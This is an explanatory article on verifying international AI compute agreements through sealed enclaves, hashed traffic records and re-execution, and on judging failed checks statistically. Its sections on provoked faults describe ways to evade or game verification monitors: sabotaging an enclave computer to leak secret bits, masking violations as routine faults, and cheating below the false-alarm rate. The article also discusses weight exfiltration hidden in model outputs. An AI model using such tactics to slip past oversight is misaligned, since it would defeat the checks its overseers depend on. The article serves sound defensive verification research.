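# Resolving a failed verification check when the evidence must stay secret

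## What does a pass-or-fail check on secret records show, and what does it hide?

A pass-or-fail check on secret records lets one party test whether another is keeping an agreement without reading the other's files. Both parties approve a computer program in advance. The program then examines the files inside an enclave, a sealed computing environment that releases only an output the parties have agreed on. In the simplest case this output, called the verdict, is a single bit, either pass or fail. Researchers have proposed such checks for agreements between rival states on artificial intelligence (AI), where the files would record the work done by a data centre's chips. The inspected party supplies the records, and the inspecting party seeks assurance. AI papers usually call these parties the "prover" and the "verifier", and nuclear papers call the inspected party the "host".

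Rivals might accept a pass-or-fail result because the alternatives are worse for at least one of them. Without any check, a state that limits its own AI work cannot know whether the other side is doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that one-sided restraint could leave that state at a strategic disadvantage. An open inspection would give a rival the things most worth stealing, which are the inspected party's code, its customers' text and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). A pass-or-fail result answers the inspecting party's question with one bit, so the inspected party knows exactly how much information it has given away.

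### Where the idea comes from

Nuclear arms control faced this problem decades earlier. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a good enough measurement also reveals the warhead's design. American weapons laboratories developed "information barriers", which put a processor between the detector and the inspector. Brookhaven's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) and Sandia's TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) both compared an item's gamma-ray spectrum with a stored template from a reference item and reported only whether the two matched. The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency pursued from 1996 to 2002, instead worked on testing whether plutonium from weapons had certain agreed attributes, such as a mass above a threshold. It never went into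 operation.

The best-documented joint attempt is the UK-Norway Initiative, which Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two countries designed a barrier together, and each built a prototype. A germanium detector fed an electronic unit, which showed a green light if the container held the declared type of radioactive material and a red light if there was too little of it or none. Both prototypes worked when tested in June 2009 on a mock warhead containing cobalt-60, in an exercise where Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspector.

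That device showed the same red light for absence and for shortage, and it deleted all its data as soon as it had shown the result, so nobody could have gone back to the measurement to find out which had caused it. The inspectors could have taken most of the hardware away for examination afterwards, but not the data-processing module, which had handled the secrets. Norway and the United Kingdom wrote that joint design was essential because the output was only a coloured light. Joint design gives both sides grounds to trust the device beforehand, but rather little to work with once the light is red.

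### The check, step by step

The most complete recent design for AI verification is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper is a draft, published so that specialists will point out its mistakes. It assumes the hardest case, in which two states are hostile to each other and one wants to break the rules undetected while the other wants to use the inspection to steal secrets.

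Recording starts before any check and runs continuously. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, sit on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. Without interpreting the traffic, a tap computes a hash of each batch, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Any change in the data changes the string, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or construct other data with the same fingerprint. Both parties receive and store the hash. It serves as a commitment, fixing the contents of the record without disclosing them to the inspecting party, while the inspected party keeps the record itself.

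A tap could leak secrets alongside the hashes, so the design restricts what it can send. It sends no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, each party records its own arrival times. A splitter in the optical fibre gives both parties the same signal, and the inspected party recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The inspected party also writes a manifest, which lists what it says each stretch of traffic was, such as an answer to a customer's prompt or a file download.

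Later, the inspecting party picks commitments at random and sends its choice into the enclave over a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction. Because the inspected party fixed its records before it knew which would be chosen, it cannot alter the chosen ones. It must then supply the plaintext behind each chosen hash, the matching manifest entries, and the details a machine needs to repeat the computation.

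The enclave is inside the inspected party's own data centre, disconnected from all networks, and contains at least three computers with different hardware, software and supply chains. The inspected party trusts one, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Cankaya doubts that two rival states could ever agree on a chip for a single shared machine, though that would be simpler. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by altering the chemical doping of the silicon, which adds no circuitry and is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. After thirty years of trying, nuclear arms-control researchers have produced only very simple mutually trusted electronics.

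Each computer independently reassembles the record, checks it against its hash, and reruns the recorded computation to see whether it produces the recorded output. Chips fast enough for this are too complicated to trust, so a small, simple device gives them the inputs, withholds the recorded output, and makes the comparison itself. This prevents a sabotaged chip from faking a match by copying the recorded output. Finally, the agreed program checks the reconstructed work against the rules, including whether it was training or ordinary use, whether the model is on the approved list, and whether it served a forbidden purpose.

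The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the enclave unless they agree. An agreed result passes through equipment that strips out any signal hidden in the light or in the timing, and both parties receive it. The result need not be strictly one bit. If everything is in order, the output can be just the list of hashes that the program checked, but if something breaks the rules it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. Both sides would then know which records had failed, though only the inspected party could look up what was in them. (Cankaya's fallback, for when the technique matures, replaces the enclave with zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing beyond that.)

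The process can also break off before any verdict on the rules, in three ways:

- The inspected party cannot produce a record, or produces one that does not match its hash. Cankaya treats this as an outright failure of the challenge.
- Re-execution does not reproduce the recorded output. The supplied details may have been false, the equipment may have had a technical problem, or the work may not have been what the inspected party claimed. This calls for an investigation.
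- The computers disagree with each other. They release no result, and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation.

What an investigation would consist of, Cankaya calls a partly political question and leaves out of scope.

A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was error or fraud, and the deterrent depends on telling them apart. The design borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea of a covert adversary, one that wants to cheat only if it can stay hidden. Cheating is not worthwhile for such an adversary when p × C > G, where p is the chance of detection, C the loss from getting caught and G the expected gain. A single detection is enough, so a modest random sample can replace total surveillance. But a stray bit flip in memory can produce the same mismatch as fraud. If a cheater can pass off half of its genuine fails as malfunctions, p × C halves. If the inspecting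 party instead treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement soon collapses under false accusations. Cankaya's paper calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that discloses more in stages until it ends in a finding of either error or malice, and asks readers what such a procedure might look like.

The AI design has one advantage over the red lamp, which is that the plaintext survives the check and the commitment prevents anyone from altering it unnoticed. A later program could examine the same record again. Cankaya counts this as a strength because a cheater would have to anticipate software that does not exist yet.

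### Where things stand in December 2026

Most of this still exists only as a proposal. Some components are available, including commercial network taps and a university prototype of a switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic. But Cankaya lists the mutual checking between distrusting processors as still needing engineering validation and deliberate attack by testers. The alarm that should go off when the processors disagree also lacks a secure design. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify AI rules, from features in the chips to whistleblower programmes. They judged that the hardware-based ones would probably remain possible to circumvent until research made substantial progress.

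The diplomacy is behind the engineering. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides later set the next session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

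The published aims of the US-China AI dialogue do not include verification. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, spoke on 10 November of exchanging good practice in testing models before release and of a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A preview from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of the Chinese state broadcaster, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed a shared grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider multilateral setting. Even a reporting line raises the secrecy problem in a small way. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expected how long the line lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

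The closest thing to a rule came from the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi made the more general point that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

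Under a separate White House accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. But that accord is between a government and companies in its own country. None of these arrangements lets one state examine another's AI records, either openly or through an enclave.

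### A hypothetical dispute

No such check is in operation, so this example is invented. State A declares that a data centre runs only approved AI models. Each month the agreed program checks 3,000 randomly chosen records from the data centre, and the enclave releases a pass or a fail for each. The records hold customer text and model weights, so State A will not show them to State B. The program wrongly fails one in 10,000 honest records.

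If all 3,000 records pass, what State B can conclude depends on how much cheating it is worried about. Assume that the program catches every violation in the records it checks. If one record in 1,000 came from an unapproved model, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, so a clean month is strong evidence against cheating on that scale. At a rate of one in 100,000, a month's sample would include one only about 3% of the time, and a full year of samples about 30%.

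A month of passed checks is no evidence about a data centre that State A never declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden sites as a separate task with its own methods. State B also cannot infer from the passes that the approved models are safe. Baker and colleagues say that whether a technical rule achieves its political purpose needs separate analysis.

Now suppose that four records fail. With an error rate of one in 10,000, State B would expect 0.3 wrong fails in a month, or about one every three months, so it suspects that State A has been running an unapproved model. State A replies that the program mishandles an unusual batch size (the number of requests that the chips process together) and that all four records came from the approved model. The only evidence the two states share is four hashes and the word "fail", so either account could be true.

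State A's engineers can inspect the four records, but their report would be another claim that State B cannot check without asking for the customer text and the weights.

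## What can cause a fail besides a violation?

State A's excuse is plausible because batch size does change a chip's arithmetic, but a cheater could offer the same excuse. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling an honest state from a cheating one the attribution problem. Possible causes of a fail include cheating, flipped bits, and software that misjudges an unusual case. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence, and wants testers to establish which false fails are typical and what causes them before anyone relies on the system.

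### Where the check stopped

A check under Cankaya's design can stop at three points before it determines whether the rules were broken, and where it stops affects who should be held responsible for the fail.

Treating a missing or altered record as a failure is strict, but the inspected party checked every hash when the tap sent it and could have objected to a wrong one. Excusing lost records would also invite a cheater to lose the incriminating ones. Still, the rule holds the inspected party responsible without proving intent. A single flipped bit in a stored file changes its hash. The design also lets the inspected party regenerate its traffic on demand instead of storing it, but an ordinary operating system may divide the same data into network packets differently on each run, so an honest party could fail to reproduce its own hash.

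If re-execution gives a different output, neither side is clearly at fault. The inspected party supplied the details for the rerun and may have made a mistake or lied, but the enclave's equipment or software could also have failed.

If the enclave's computers disagree, the enclave itself is suspect. All of them received the same inputs, so at least one made an error or was sabotaged. A two-to-one split doesn't show which computer is at fault, because the outvoted state may suspect that its rival has compromised the third party's machine.

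In the invented dispute, State B doesn't even know whether the four records broke a rule or whether the reruns merely came out differently.

### A violation or a wrong entry

Suppose State A ran an unapproved model but declared the approved one. The enclave reruns the approved model on the same prompt, gets different text, and fails the record. Now suppose State A ran the approved model but logged the wrong software version. The enclave reruns the approved model with the wrong software, gets slightly different numbers, and may fail that record too.

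Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured how much such an entry matters. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, the software layer beneath AI programs on NVIDIA chips, changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 left them unchanged. A technician who installed a major update without logging it could therefore cause every record from those machines to fail verification. This common-mode error, in which one fault makes many checks fail together, would look like large-scale cheating from outside.

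Honest logs contain mistakes. *Hearsay* (2026) applied two checks to 395 unaltered records of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step. Most flags came from bookkeeping problems, such as output that the logging software had cut short. A few entries were misleading, and one flag pointed to a real fault. The study also planted false entries by making the software report a failed test as passed. Comparing the records with a separate log from the underlying machine exposed all 11 of the false entries that took effect and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs. So a second record that the first logger doesn't control can separate a false entry from a true one. The network taps give the enclave such a record for traffic, but a tap on the outside cable doesn't show how many requests a chip was processing together.

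### How exactly can a computation be repeated?

AI chips round their results as they add, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and the batch size. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested programs that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs were identical, but changing the batch size shifted the numbers by about one ten-millionth, and by about a thousand times more at the lower precision that AI chips often use. Results also differed between x86 and ARM, the two main families of processor. Cankaya's enclave deliberately contains different hardware, so rounding alone could make its honest computers produce different results.

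These differences are tiny, but they can change what a language model writes. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores the candidates, adds some randomness and takes the highest. If two candidates nearly tie, a rounding difference can swap them, which changes the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with the randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

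**Statistical checks.** Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates this noise. The provider and the checker share a seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. The checker runs the finished text back through the model to see which token it would have picked at each position, so one early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. More than 98% of tokens matched. Each token that didn't match gets a score for how far it fell behind the checker's choice, and the average over many tokens decides whether the batch fails.

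The researchers tested this on three open models, with 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens per set-up, and judged it at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test detected a model with weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly after 300 tokens (above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The check did worse when the honest hardware varied. For one of the three models, it could no longer reliably distinguish honest runs from runs with slightly more randomness than declared. One honest set-up ran the same model on a different software package. It diverged about as much as a real misconfiguration did, so the researchers left it out of their main baseline and wrote that the user has to decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise. Two rival states would have to make the same decision in advance by listing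 the chips and software that count as compliant.

A low error rate per token can still mean a high one per record. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used a related method to look for stolen weights hidden in a model's ordinary answers. They found that rounding left the next token open at about 2% of positions. In one model, about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens received the most suspicious score possible. If such tokens were spread evenly, about 40% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one. (The paper's overall false-alarm rate is hard to pin down, since the abstract gives it as below 1% and the list of contributions as 0.01%.)

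In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested 250 honest answers from each of four models. Depending on the model, between 41.2% and 87.2% of the answers contained at least one token that the rerun did not reproduce. At those rates, a program that failed every such record would fail about 1,200 to 2,600 of State A's 3,000 records in a month of perfect compliance.

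Honest mismatches affected roughly 10 to 40% of tokens where the top two candidates were closest, and fewer than 0.1% where the gap between them was widest. A mismatch at a wide gap is therefore much harder to explain as honest. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add up such evidence over many answers, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1% as long as the prompts and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

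**Exact checks.** Cankaya's bit-exact study tries to remove the noise altogether. It ran unmodified software on rented NVIDIA chips, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens, and repeated runs agreed to the last bit when the conditions stayed the same. According to Cankaya, a checker can reproduce the output exactly if the log contains:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the format actually used
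- the way the work was split across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

The only true randomness came from atomic additions, in which many threads add to the same memory location in whatever order they arrive. Some software for compressed models uses these additions. One compressed model gave identical results with one routine and varying results with another.

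Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so an enclave would not need the same chips as the data centre. For the attention part of a small model, at 4,000 tokens, it matched the real hardware on all 71 million intermediate values compared. Checking 3,200 answers a day this way would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, but the overhead of imitation raises that to at least thirty. The program covers only NVIDIA chips and does not yet handle the "mixture of experts" design that most leading models use, although models of that type did give identical results when rerun on real chips.

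Cankaya claims that logging the batch size along with the output "removes any plausible deniability in output numerics". That seems true only if the log is accurate, because an exact comparison can also fail an honest record with one wrong entry. State A's excuse that it logged the wrong batch size can at least be tested, since a rerun at the correct size should match. The excuse could also explain why so few records failed, because neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave the same numbers, and a record with a wrong entry could then still pass.

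Developers can also choose software that gives the same result at every batch size, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. This would rule out batch size as an excuse for a failed check, but inspectors could no longer infer the batch size from the output, and they might want it as a clue to undeclared work.

Training is harder to replay than ordinary use. It adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, and a step in which the chips pool their adjustments. Both can use atomic additions, so two honest runs may differ at random however good the log is. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so small differences carry forward. Cankaya found atomic additions in the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a software library, but did not test training. Deterministic replacements exist, and Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer them.

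Evidence from training is also harder to capture, because the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or copy the very fast traffic between its chips, as Cankaya explains in the system design. Unless an agreement requires deterministic software from the start, a mismatch in a training record is weaker evidence of cheating than one in a record of ordinary use.

### Errors in the rule or the program

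A record can fail because of how programmers turned the agreement's text into code. Suppose the rule allows only approved models, and the program enforces it with a list of fingerprints of their weights. If State A serves an approved model in a compressed format, the fingerprint doesn't match and the record fails, although the negotiators never discussed whether a compressed copy counts as the same model. The rerun works correctly, and all the computers agree on the fail because they apply the same list.

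*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade the independence of AI auditors, describes this weakness in general terms. The people who wrote a checker and the people who set up the system it checks can share a mistaken specification, which no software inventory will list. A checker that reads records through the same connector as the system it checks also inherits that connector's faults, such as a limit on how much it can read. If the enclave's computers shared code that cut long records short, they would all fail the same long records. Agreement between them is good evidence against a fault in one machine but much weaker evidence against a bug in the agreed program, which would have to be shown separately.

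A bug in the inspected party's own software can cause an accurate fail even when there is no violation. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. A correct rerun would not have matched those answers, although Anthropic was running its own model and hiding nothing.

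### Hardware faults, accidental and provoked

The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it happens. A flip in a stored record produces a hash mismatch. A flip in the original computation permanently leaves a wrong output in the record, so every later rerun will differ from it in the same way. A flip in one of the enclave's computers makes that computer's output differ from the others', and the difference should disappear on a second attempt.

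Cankaya names bit flips as a cause but gives no rate for them, and the bit-exact experiments are too small to measure it. A perfect match on 71 million values reveals little about a fault that occurs once in many billions. The two states could measure the rate themselves by running computations with known answers on the same machines. Without a measured rate, State B cannot judge how often to believe that a hardware fault caused a fail.

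Either side could also cause a fault on purpose. For example, the inspecting party could sabotage its own computer in the enclave so that it gives a wrong result whenever a certain secret bit is 1. The computers would then disagree, the enclave would release nothing, and the inspecting party would learn the bit from the missing output. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on a rate of such faults above which they are treated as suspicious.

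The inspected party has reasons to cause faults. It could make its computer produce a conflicting result whenever the sample included an incriminating record, to prevent a verdict. It could also cause harmless faults regularly, so that a real fail would look like another harmless fault.

### Errors of judgement by an AI classifier

Some rules need judgement. A rerun can show that a model wrote a text without showing that the text was meant for fraud, and Cankaya's design would use AI "inspector agents" to look for forbidden purposes. Rowstron (2026) tested a system of this kind in *Agentic Witnessing*. One AI agent reads secret files and answers true-or-false questions from another agent, which acts for the inspecting party and never sees the files.

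Rowstron tried it on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Five questions covered whether the code matched the paper, whether it had produced the paper's results, whether it was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct.

As a control, Rowstron repeated the audit with the wrong paper for each codebase. The answers to the two questions about the paper were then all "no", as they should have been. The other three questions concern only the code, so their answers should not have changed, but 18 of the 63 (29%) did. Rowstron reports under 20%, which fits only if the 18 are divided by all 105 answers.

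The changed answers looked like borderline cases. Rowstron did not check every verdict by hand, so the 29% measures the system's consistency, not its accuracy. The test used an emulated enclave and sent the material to an outside commercial model, which rival states would be unlikely to accept. Even so, if a treaty rule depended on questions like these, a second run on the same records could turn a fail into a pass.

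### Verdicts with more than two values

Rowstron's auditor may answer true, false, unsure or error, and a filter blocks anything else. "Error" covers defects in the evidence itself, such as a file that doesn't match the fingerprint fixed at the start. With four possible answers instead of two, each answer can leak up to two bits of secret information instead of one. Rowstron's limit of 40 questions therefore caps the leak at about 80 bits per session, compared with 40 bits for true-or-false answers.

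An "error" value seems worth that drawback. Even a one-bit design has a third outcome, because the enclave releases nothing when its computers disagree, and both sides notice. Calling that outcome an "error" reveals nothing new and keeps a broken computer from counting against the inspected party. If "error" also covered failed reruns, State B would know which kind of problem it had with the four records. A cheater would then prefer an error to a fail, so errors would need consequences of their own.

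The case for allowing an "unsure" result is weaker. It suits an AI classifier, which would otherwise have to give a definite yes or no in borderline cases. But if "unsure" has no consequences, a cheater can try to make its records ambiguous, and if it counts as a fail, the extra option adds nothing. Limiting the number of unsure results would be a workable compromise.

More labels also help only if honest records rarely receive the worst one. Rinberg and colleagues sort tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous. In simulations by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, an alarm set to go off at the first dangerous token did so in nearly every run of 250 honest answers.

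Rowstron advises users to read the full verdict, not just its one-word summary. In that system, the questioning agent builds the full verdict from a series of short answers, so it gets the extra detail by asking more questions.

### Telling the causes apart

Some of these observations require a second run or the inspected party's help, and a single fail may fit several rows.

| Cause | Observation that would tell it apart |
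|---|---|
| Real violation | The mismatch remains on every computer and after every plausible correction to the log, or a sound rerun confirms forbidden work. |
| Wrong record-keeping | Correcting one entry, such as the software version, makes the record pass. Other records from the same machines often fail too. |
| Rounding differences | Mismatches occur almost only where two tokens nearly tied, and they disappear when the rerun uses the original chip type, software and batch size. |
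| Badly coded rule | The rerun matches and the computers agree, but the code's result conflicts with the text of the agreement. |
| Bug in the agreed program | Fails share an unusual feature, such as length, and harmless test records with that feature also fail. |
| Bug in the inspected party's software | A rerun with the faulty version reproduces the output, and a rerun with the correct version does not. |
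| Accidental hardware fault | One computer disagrees once and then agrees on a second run. If the fault hit the original computation, one isolated record keeps failing. |
| AI classifier's error | The rerun matches, but the classifier's answer changes when it judges the same record again. |
| Provoked fault | Faults exceed the measured normal rate, and they follow one party's computer or particular records. |

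## How many false fails should an agreement tolerate?

Investigating why a record failed takes time and may expose secrets, so State B needs a rule for when to start. The two states therefore agree on a tolerance, the number of fails in a given period that they will accept without investigating. State B will soon accuse an honest partner if the tolerance is zero, but State A can cheat without triggering an investigation if it is too high.

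### The cost of waiting for more fails

Suppose State A is honest and has an average of 0.3 wrong fails a month, each independent of the others. The number of wrong fails in a month then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the average. The chance of none is e^(−0.3), or 74%, and State A has at least one wrong fail in the other 26% of months.

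Now suppose State A uses an unapproved model for one record in 1,000. The sample contains three violations on average, and false fails raise the expected number of fails to 3.3.

| Fails needed before State B acts | Honest State A triggers action in a given month | Honest State A triggers action at least once in a year | Cheating on 0.1% of records triggers action in a given month |
|---|---|---|---|
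| 1 | 26% | 97% | 96% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 36% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 4% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 42% |

If State B waits for three fails before accusing its partner, it almost never accuses an honest one, but it has only a 64% chance of catching a cheat in a given month. If the cheating continues, the delay is short, because the chance of catching it rises to 87% within two months and 95% within three. Cheating that needs only one month would go undetected about one time in three.

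The number of sites also matters. If the agreement covers 20 data centres like this one, the three-fail rule wrongly triggers action at one or more of them in about 58% of years, even though it looks safe for a single site.

A larger sample reduces both false alarms and missed cheating. With 9,000 records a month and a rule of five fails, an honest State A triggers action in about 0.2% of months, and the same cheat triggers it in 97%. The larger sample requires three times as much re-execution and passes more secret data through the enclave.

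These figures all depend on the assumed error rate. If one in 1,000 honest records failed, a low rate compared with some of the measured mismatch rates, an honest State A would trigger the three-fail rule in 58% of months.

In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, the political scientist Barry O'Neill (1991) warned against judging a check by its detection rate alone. In 1979, he recounts, American intelligence agencies rated their ability to verify a treaty as "high confidence" if they had at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. But an agency could reach 100% by treating every scrap of evidence as a violation. O'Neill instead proposed a curve that plots the chance of a correct accusation against the chance of a false one for every possible threshold. The last column of the table, plotted against the second, gives four points on such a curve. A government should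 choose its point on the curve based on how likely it thinks cheating is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do it.

### What four fails prove

State B has seen four fails and wants to know how likely it is that State A cheated. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of cheating after the fails are State B's odds before them, multiplied by how much more likely four fails are if State A cheated than if it was honest.

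Say State B believed beforehand that there was a 1% chance of cheating on 0.1% of records in any given month. Imagine a million such months. State A cheats in 10,000 of them, and about 4,200 of those produce four or more fails. It is honest in the other 990,000, and only about 260 of those do. So when State B sees four or more fails, the probability of cheating is about 4,200 out of 4,460, or 94%. (Using the exact count of four brings it down to 88%, because "four or more" also covers the months with five or six fails, which point more strongly to cheating.)

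How likely cheating seems after four fails depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. A government that first put the chance at 0.1% would raise it to 61%, and one that first put it at 10% would raise it to 99%. O'Neill points out that both would be reasoning correctly, since a prior belief can rest on real experience of the other side.

Now suppose that in 1% of months a common-mode error, such as a bug in the agreed program or an unlogged software update, makes at least four honest records fail. In the million imaginary months, this adds 10,000 in which State A is honest but State B sees four or more fails. The probability of cheating falls to about 4,200 out of 14,460, or 29%.

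The 94% came from treating the four records as four separate accidents, which would be an extraordinary coincidence in an honest month. If a single bug produced all four, one accident is enough to explain them. For the probability of cheating to stay above 90%, State B would have to be confident that such a bug occurs in fewer than about one month in 5,000. Showing that from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 months without a case. Running many data centres at once would hardly speed this up, because they would all use the same agreed program and could share the same bug.

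Independence is therefore the weakest assumption in the calculation. An agreement could rely on it less by counting incidents instead of records, so that fails from the same machine, software version or hour count as one. A cheat could exploit this by putting all its unapproved work on one machine, so a group of related fails would count once towards the tolerance but would still have to prompt a question about what the records have in common.

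### Deterrence when an alarm can be wrong

A tolerance also affects whether State A will try to cheat. Cankaya's condition for deterrence is that the chance of detection times the loss must exceed the gain (p × C > G). This simplifies a theory with a stricter requirement.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies parties who compute a joint result from private inputs. It gives each protocol a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party's strategy gives it a chance q of cheating successfully, the others must catch it with probability at least ε × q. The requirement scales with q because a party that behaves honestly 99% of the time cannot be caught more than 1% of the time, so a flat requirement such as 50% would be impossible to meet.

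In the main protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the program, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies, with each input bit split into three shares, give ε = 1/2. Ten copies and ten shares give about 0.9. In the strictest version of the definition, a party that gets caught also learns nothing, because getting caught is less of a deterrent if the cheater can keep what it gained.

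Aumann and Lindell also require that the protocol accuse a party only if it really cheated. They explain why with a coin toss in which a dishonest player makes 1 come up twice as often as 0. No single toss can prove the cheating, because an honest coin also comes up 1 half the time. A fail verdict has the same weakness, since honest records sometimes fail. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a later paper, goes further by giving the party that detects cheating a certificate it can show to a judge, which nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. A fail from the enclave is much weaker evidence than such a certificate.

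Deterrence therefore has to allow for wrong accusations. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, did this for a treaty that limits the size of nuclear tests. Rearranged into the terms above, the condition for State A to comply becomes:

p × C > G + f × W

Here f is the chance that State B accuses State A even though State A complied, and W is what State A loses when that happens. False accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If State B accused State A every month whether or not it complied, State A would lose nothing further by cheating.

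As an invented example, suppose G is 1 and C and W are both 2. Using the monthly chances in the table, the left side exceeds the right by 0.4 if State B acts on one fail, by 0.6 if it waits for two, and by 0.3 if it waits for three. If it waits for four, the difference is −0.2, so cheating is worthwhile. A tolerance that is too strict can therefore deter cheating less than a slightly looser one.

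Weissenberger's inspecting party prefers the loosest rule that still deters, which is three fails in this example, to the rule that deters most. Once the other side complies, false accusations are the only harm left to avoid, and a looser rule produces fewer of them. But if G were 1.3 instead of 1, a three-fail rule would no longer deter State A, while a two-fail rule still would. Weissenberger regards some caution as natural here, because a small error in setting the threshold can cause a large loss.

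In the model, State B also has a commitment problem. If it believes its rule has deterred State A, it should conclude that any alarm is probably false, and it will be tempted to ignore alarms. If State A expects this, the rule no longer deters. This is a reason to write the tolerance and the consequences of exceeding it into the agreement, so that State B doesn't decide afresh after each fail.

Weissenberger then allows for uncertainty about whether State A would always violate, always comply, or comply only if the check deterred it. If the last is likely enough, State B should set its threshold to deter violations. Otherwise it does better to weigh the evidence case by case with Bayes' rule, and under some conditions it is better off not verifying.

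O'Neill found that deterrence can also make a good check look worse. In one of his examples, a crude test flags 30% of violations and 20% of honest behaviour, while an improved test flags 76% and 10%. Because the other side knows how good the test is, its chance of cheating drops from 53% with the crude test to 12% with the improved one. After a flag, the probability of guilt is 63% with the crude test but only 50% with the improved one, which is more reliable but is used where cheating is much less likely to begin with. Doubt after a fail can therefore be a sign that the check is working. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible, a standard that could have led them to choose the worse test.

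### Cheating within the expected error rate

Commenters on Cankaya's draft objected that a cheating party could succeed without avoiding the sample. If it kept its violations about as rare as the false alarms, an inspecting party used to false alarms might dismiss the violations too. The commenters thought this especially likely where AI inspectors judge what the work was for, since those inspectors would often raise false alarms.

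In the running example, suppose State A cheats on one record in 10,000, which doubles the expected fails from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. The three-fail rule would then trigger action in only 2.3% of months. Whether that matters depends on the size of the data centre. At 100 million requests a day, cheating at this rate would mean 10,000 forbidden requests a day. Cankaya wants evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. He asks other researchers what scale of evasion would matter, so that part of the tolerance is still undecided.

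State B can add up fails over a longer period. In a year, an honest State A should average 3.6 fails and the cheat 7.2. If State B acts at eight or more, it wrongly accuses an honest partner in 3% of years and catches the cheat in 43%. Over three years, acting at 18 or more keeps the false-accusation rate at 3% and raises the chance of catching the cheat to 81%. Sampling 108,000 records in one month would give the same result without the three-year wait. These tests work only if State B knows the honest error rate to much better than a factor of two, because otherwise it could mistake a doubled rate for an ordinary one.

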